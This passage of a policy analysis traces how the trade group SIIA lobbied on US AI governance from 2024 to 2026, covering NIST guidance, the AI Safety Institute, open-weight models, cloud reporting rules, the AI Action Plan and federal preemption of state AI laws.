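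NIST's final profile is a compromise that gave SIIA the voluntary wording it wanted and supporters of audits a recommendation that customers could later write into contracts. It suggests independent evaluations whose type and rigour are "proportional to the identified risks". It also says that people who run exercises such as red-teaming should not be directly involved in developing the same model, a condition a company can meet with its own staff. NIST suggests red-teaming to find unforeseen failures, but does not prescribe a checklist.

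SIIA supported work on the missing standards. When the Senate Commerce Committee approved a group of AI bills in 2024, SIIA endorsed seven of them. One was the Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have directed NIST to write voluntary guidelines for evaluating AI systems, including evaluations by outside parties.

### Support for the AI Safety Institute

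The Future of AI Innovation Act, another of the seven, would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. Without one, a new administration could close or reshape the institute. In an earlier statement on its strategy, SIIA had called the institute a future "cornerstone" of AI safety science and asked Congress to give the Commerce Department the authority and money to run it.

SIIA also belonged to the institute's consortium, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that advised on its work. Membership gave SIIA a way to influence guidance beyond public comments. The institute could test models and publish advice but could not fine a company or block a product, which helps explain why SIIA, which was wary of binding rules, wanted to strengthen it.

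### Open models and the meaning of "dual-use"

EO 14110 also required a study of powerful models with widely available weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take them back. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, was assigned the study. SIIA joined three other groups in another request for 60 more days to comment, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Multi-Association NTIA Comment Extension Request* (2024), dated 14 March. SIIA filed its comments on 27 March.

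In its *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024), SIIA argued that AI models can be open to different degrees. A developer can let people use a model through a website, let them fine-tune it through an interface, release the weights under a restrictive licence, or publish the weights, code and training data for any use. SIIA wanted the government to consider how open each model is along with its other features.

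SIIA also wanted the government to consider marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. It relied on a February 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who judged the added risk low for automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for fake intimate images of real people. Those findings concern the models of early 2024, so they cannot show that later, much stronger models add little risk. SIIA accepted that its approach would have to adapt as models changed. It also urged Congress to criminalize creating and spreading fake intimate images, and the Take It Down Act of 2025 criminalized publishing them.

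SIIA's narrow reading of "dual-use foundation model" is more questionable. EO 14110 applied the term to a model with "high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or one that a user could easily modify to reach that level. These tasks included helping non-experts make weapons and automating cyberattacks. SIIA pointed out that size alone did not qualify a model, and concluded that a large language model should not qualify if its safeguards made it "extremely difficult to modify" for such purposes.

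But the order covered models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against dangerous use. A chatbot trained to refuse questions about nerve agents may still contain the answers. SIIA's reading makes sense only if the developer has removed the dangerous ability, perhaps by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. Developers would find it especially hard to qualify open models for SIIA's exemption, since anyone with the weights can try to train away the refusals.

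The reading would also have weakened the reporting system, which required developers of dual-use models to give the government their red-team results. A developer that trusted its safeguards could have decided its model was exempt, and the government would not have received the results that might have shown that the developer was wrong.

SIIA also objected to the order's threshold of 10^26 computing operations, above which developers had to report. It preferred qualitative measures, because a model above the threshold might be less dangerous than one below it. That is true, but a developer can estimate how much computation a training run will use before starting it, and can test what the model can do only after building it. A threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide who must test and report, even if it is a poor measure of danger.

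### Guidance on misuse

The AI Safety Institute's first publication was the July 2024 draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024). It listed seven objectives for developers, including measuring the risk of misuse, managing that risk before widening access to a model, and collecting information about misuse after release.

SIIA (2024) replied on 9 September that many of the practices lacked technical guidance. It wanted the institute to supply that guidance or label those practices "aspirational". Abbate and Lekas explained in *Why the NIST AISI Guidance on Managing Misuse Risk Could Benefit From Refinements*, an article about the filing, that developers should be able to tell which recommendations they could carry out immediately. The label would be honest, but companies might take it as permission to do nothing. It could also end up on the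 practices that matter most, because measurement is weakest for some of the gravest harms, such as help with biological weapons.

SIIA feared that lawmakers would turn NIST's voluntary guidance into legal duties, and pointed to Colorado's new AI law, which refers to it. The danger is greatest for developers of open models, who have less control over how people use them. SIIA went too far in predicting that companies would be expected to eliminate any possibility of harm, because NIST's draft let each organisation set its own risk tolerance.

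SIIA also warned that publishing details of a model's safeguards could give attackers a "roadmap". The institute had anticipated this risk and advised developers to share details "without rendering the safeguards ineffective", but SIIA found the wording too broad. More precise advice about what to publish and what to show only to trusted testers would have met SIIA's concern while still giving everyone else some information about the safeguards.

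Finally, SIIA wanted guidance for everyone who handles a model, not only its original developer. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, made the same request. Deployers often see misuse that the developer cannot, especially when they run an open model on their own machines. The institute issued a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked EO 14110. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), this draft had more guidance for organisations across the AI supply chain.

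NIST has since returned to what developers should disclose. Its *Extended Outline* (2025) sought comments by 17 October 2025 on a proposed standard for documenting datasets and models. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is a NIST draft on the documentation that organisations make public. No SIIA comment on either document was found.

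## What SIIA asked of the Trump administration after the revocation

In a December 2024 memo to the Trump transition team, SIIA (2024) recalled its good relations with the first Trump administration and made recommendations on AI, digital policy, education and innovation. SIIA did not ask Trump to revoke or keep EO 14110, but several of its requests would have preserved work that agencies had done under the order.

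### The transition memo

SIIA wanted the Commerce Department to keep testing foundation models, with developers taking part voluntarily. It asked for clearer roles for NIST, the AI Safety Institute and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. SIIA did not explain in its memo what was unclear. One likely concern is that developers may hesitate to show unreleased models to government scientists if the results could reach BIS.

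SIIA also wanted the government to "incentivize adoption" of the AI RMF rather than impose prescriptive rules, but it named no incentive. Giving adopters an advantage in bidding for federal contracts would cost the public little, while protecting them from lawsuits could leave injured people without a remedy. SIIA asked Trump to keep agencies' Chief AI Officers, leave oversight to each sector's regulators and override the "patchwork" of state AI laws.

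A month later, SIIA repeated most of these requests in its 2025 priorities. It now wanted federal "policies and legislation" to preempt state law, whereas in the memo it had mentioned only policies. It also asked Congress to strengthen voluntary oversight of AI safety, which SIIA (2024) had supported in a letter the previous October.

SIIA wanted the government to focus export controls on keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. It opposed controls on AI models and cloud computing, which it considered unworkable and likely to help China. The memo links to an April 2024 filing that explains the reasoning on cloud services.

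### The proposed rule for cloud providers

In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule to carry out two executive orders. Trump signed the first on his last full day in office in 2021 to stop foreign hackers from misusing rented American servers. The second was EO 14110. The rule would require cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers before opening an account, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have to report transactions in which a foreign person trained, or might train, a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

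SIIA (2024) supported the rule's aim but thought the reporting duty was partly illegal. The Stored Communications Act generally bars cloud companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process, such as a subpoena, and an executive order cannot override a statute. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, also backed the rule's general goal but warned that the reports would compel providers to violate the Act (CDT, 2024). Its agreement strengthens SIIA's objection because it was defending customers' privacy rather than cloud companies' sales.

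SIIA also objected to the definitions. A provider would have to report a transaction that "could result in" the training of a covered model, and almost any purchase of computing power could do so eventually. "Training" might include fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model. But a provider normally sees only how much computing power a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure. SIIA therefore wanted the reporting duty to depend on technical criteria that providers can observe.

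In its comments on open models a month earlier, SIIA preferred qualitative measures to EO 14110's computing threshold. That position is hard to reconcile with this request, because a cloud provider can measure computation but cannot judge the qualities of a model it never sees.

SIIA predicted that hackers would evade the identity checks by using false names, intermediaries or foreign providers. It cited a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which found the usefulness of such checks unclear at best. The objection is convincing for a hacker who needs one server for an afternoon, but weaker for someone training a large model, who must rent many chips for weeks and will attract more attention.

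To estimate the cost, SIIA noted that American banks had spent about 5.2% of their revenue on customer checks in 2019. It applied the same percentage to US cloud infrastructure revenue of $48.6 billion and got about $2.5 billion a year. But SIIA also argued in the filing that opening a bank account is "vastly different" from opening a cloud account, so by its own reasoning the estimate is unreliable.

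SIIA wanted Commerce to write separate rules for the two orders and to replace the identity checks with a programme to deter abuse. Government and industry would develop best practices that providers would have to adopt, so SIIA was accepting a binding duty that its members would help define. It made similar requests in a joint letter that SIIA (2024) publicised the same day.

In its 2025 priorities, SIIA extended its objection to controls on "AI diffusion", the spread of American AI technology abroad. In July 2025, while Commerce was revising its AI Diffusion Rule, SIIA asked Lutnick for a temporary programme to help companies move chips to their own overseas data centres. SIIA also had concerns about the Chip Security Act, a bill to require tracking mechanisms in chips, according to its newsletter for that month (SIIA, 2025).

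### Reactions to the revocation

SIIA reacted quietly when Trump revoked EO 14110. In its February 2025 newsletter, SIIA (2025) said it expected a new order soon and reported that the trade publication Inside AI Policy had quoted it on the revocation. The newsletter did not reproduce the quotation, and no copy was found. The newsletter lists no formal statement on the revocation, although SIIA had issued one that month on a Biden order about cybersecurity.

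The administration argued that government should not slow private innovation. NITRD's *Request for Information* (2025), which sought views on the AI Action Plan, promised to prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) agreed with the aims of Trump's replacement order. SIIA's own filings contain more specific arguments for revocation. SIIA had complained that the definition of dual-use models in Biden's order was hard to apply and that the cloud rule would cover nearly every foreign customer. Biden had also acted without a new vote in Congress when he ordered private developers to report to the government.

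New America, a think tank, replied in its comments on the Action Plan that Biden had built on work begun in Trump's first term. It argued that much of EO 14110 served the "human flourishing" that Trump's new order was meant to promote, because people will not adopt AI unless they trust it to be safe, effective and fair.

New America's argument is strong for NIST's guidance and for the safeguards on agencies' own use of AI. Both placed few direct duties on private developers, so abandoning them would bring developers little relief. The argument is weaker for the reporting rules, which did burden companies. But without those rules, the government learns about dangerous abilities mainly from developers that choose to share their results.

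### The letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick

SIIA used the argument about Trump's first term when NIST's budget and staff came under threat. It led a letter to Lutnick dated 10 March 2025, *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), which the i2Coalition published. The other signatories included the industry groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), as well as Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy, which campaign for stronger AI safeguards.

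The eight groups warned that "downsizing NIST" would weaken the American AI industry. They described NIST's AI work as "begun under President Trump's first term" and traced it to his 2019 order, which directed NIST to plan federal involvement in technical standards. They presented the AI RMF as part of the same "light-touch, non-regulatory approach". They did not mention Biden, EO 14110 or the AI Safety Institute.

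The signatories' account of the history was selective but had a sound basis. NIST had published the AI RMF under Biden, but Congress had passed the bill that called for it during Trump's first term. Lutnick could therefore keep the work without appearing to preserve a Biden programme. The signatories also accepted a shift towards security. Lutnick made that shift three months later, when he turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI.

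Industry and safety groups could both sign the letter because it concerned NIST's capacity, and both want the government to employ people who can measure what AI systems do. The signatories did not say whether tests should be compulsory or what should happen to a model that fails one. They would probably have disagreed on those questions.

Lennett (2026) reported that lawmakers had largely rejected the administration's proposed cuts to science funding, and that the House had passed bills to maintain or increase the budgets of NIST and other research bodies. A month later, in its statement on the Future of AI Innovation Act, SIIA complained that Britain's AI Security Institute still had ten times the staff. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI also backed the bill, and the Alliance wanted Congress to follow it with legislation on AI's effects on workers and families.

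### The AI Action Plan

SIIA responded to the request for views on the Action Plan in March 2025. Searches did not find the text of its response, though it may be among the responses NITRD has published. SIIA (2025) wrote in its April newsletter that its recommendations covered governance, global leadership, workforce and education, infrastructure, and federal adoption of AI.

The transition memo is therefore the best available record of what SIIA wanted from the plan. The White House published the plan in July 2025 with more than 90 instructions to agencies. In its July newsletter, SIIA listed 15 types of action that it said it had long advocated. The right-hand column below is based on that newsletter.

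| SIIA's request in December 2024 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Encourage companies to adopt the AI RMF | Partly matched. Keeps the framework but calls for changes |
| Test models voluntarily, with clear roles for Commerce bodies | Partly matched. CAISI leads evaluations for national security |
| Keep Chief AI Officers | Largely matched. Formalises their council |
| Expand the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data | Matched. Expands the pilot |
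| Avoid export controls on AI models and cloud services | Unclear. Promotes the spread of secure US technology, but supports controls to stop its diversion |
| Preempt state AI laws | Partly matched. Does not call for legislation, but tells the government to consider state AI rules when awarding some grants |

SIIA had good reason to welcome the plan. It also noted that a White House press release had mentioned SIIA, but the administration was gathering endorsements from many groups. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), for example, quotes the American Society of Association Executives, which represents people who run associations.

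The provision on grants gave SIIA much less than preemption would have. A state might lose federal money because of its AI law, but companies would still have to obey that law.

### The revision of the AI RMF

SIIA's summary said that the plan would maintain the AI RMF, "albeit with some changes". According to Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework*, the plan calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

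Losing the climate material would probably matter little to SIIA, which had already asked NIST to treat environmental impact separately from other AI risks. Losing the advice on bias would probably matter more, because "fair, with harmful bias managed" is one of the seven characteristics around which SIIA wanted companies to organise their work. NIST could delete references to diversity programmes and still tell companies to test for bias. If it also deleted the advice on bias, an employer with a discriminatory hiring tool would remain liable under Title VII but would have less help finding the fault.

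Ten trade groups asked Lutnick in February 2026 to keep the framework. Axios named six of them, including BSA and the American Bankers Association, but not SIIA. The groups' members had spent time and money building compliance programmes around the framework, and lobbyists feared a broad rewrite would disrupt those programmes. Lobbyists also thought a rewrite could lead states to issue their own risk frameworks, which would add to the patchwork that SIIA wants to end.

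The lobbyists expected a new version soon, but no revised text was found.

### Voluntary testing in the June 2026 order

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI came close to SIIA's request for voluntary testing. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" access to models before release but does not require it. The order also disclaims any intent to require a licence to develop or publish a model.

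SIIA had wanted the Commerce Department to run such tests. Under the order, the National Security Agency administers classified benchmarks, according to another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), and the government manages a review period before release. An intelligence agency may be better equipped to judge whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. But unlike with NIST's published methods, outside researchers cannot check a classified benchmark, and a developer may not learn exactly why its model did badly.

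### The dispute over state laws

In October 2025, SIIA responded to an OSTP request for views on regulatory reform. The text of the filing was not found, but SIIA (2025) summarised it in a newsletter as a call for a cohesive federal approach that would support innovation, protect national security and make the country more competitive. That month Paul Lekas, SIIA's head of public policy, wrote an essay about SB 53, California's new transparency law for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. He argued that the law should prompt Congress to create a national framework for overseeing such models.

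SIIA went further in January 2026 with a legislative roadmap that proposed baseline safeguards for foundation models. No copy of the roadmap was found, so it is unclear whether the safeguards would bind developers. If Congress preempted binding state laws and replaced them with only voluntary guidance, the public would lose protections that courts can enforce.

SIIA does not oppose every state AI law. In July 2025 it urged New York's governor to veto the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which it considered too broad and prescriptive. Three months later it praised California's governor for signing SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that it said provided safeguards without stifling innovation. A federal law that displaced all state AI rules would also displace SB 243. SIIA called for a "uniform field" of regulation without explaining which state laws should survive.

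Opponents of preemption argue that states are acting because Congress has not. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes legislators of both parties filling a "policy vacuum". States can also respond quickly to new harms and test narrow protections, as Best Law Firms' *Proposed Artificial Intelligence Framework Prioritizes National Uniformity* notes. Other states can avoid repeating one state's failed experiment, but a bad federal law affects everyone. The danger is greatest if Congress blocks state laws before agreeing on its own. The Senate rejected that course in 2025, voting 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to ML Strategies.

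SIIA replies that a single federal standard would give companies consistent, interoperable rules and protect innovation. This argument is most persuasive for frontier models, because a developer usually sells the same model in every state, so the strictest state can in effect set the rules for people who never elected its legislators. It is less persuasive for hiring or housing tools, because employers and landlords already follow laws that vary by state and can adjust how they use a product.

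Only Congress can fully stop the growth of state AI laws, but Trump tried to discourage them without waiting for legislation. In December 2025 he signed an order that made preemption an explicit goal. MultiState reported that the order's threat to withhold broadband money had influenced Virginia legislators to hold back on AI bills. But the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline to identify the state laws it considered onerous, and states kept introducing bills.

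The White House sent Congress a legislative framework on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to let the courts decide whether training on copyrighted material is lawful, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). The law firm Baker Donelson says the framework opposes a new federal AI rulemaking body and relies on existing regulators and industry-led standards. The framework largely matched SIIA's 2023 blueprint and copyright position. SIIA issued a statement on the framework that month, but no copy was found.

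The first detailed compromise in Congress suited SIIA less well. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, frontier developers would have to report to the government and undergo outside audits, and could face civil penalties, as Samp, Tobey and colleagues explain in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). SIIA had asked NIST not to treat outside audits as a "must have" even in voluntary guidance.

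The compromise also drew criticism from those who wanted stricter rules. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported opposition from unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats, and Roll Call quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The preemption might not satisfy companies either, since states could resume legislating after three years.

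By late November, Congress was considering a federal "floor", a minimum standard that states could exceed. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that technology companies had lost fights over preemption in the Senate and Connecticut, and that CCIA's president was leading the industry's campaign. No SIIA statement on the June draft or the later bills was found. A floor could give SIIA the national framework it has asked for on frontier models, but companies would still have to follow stricter state laws.
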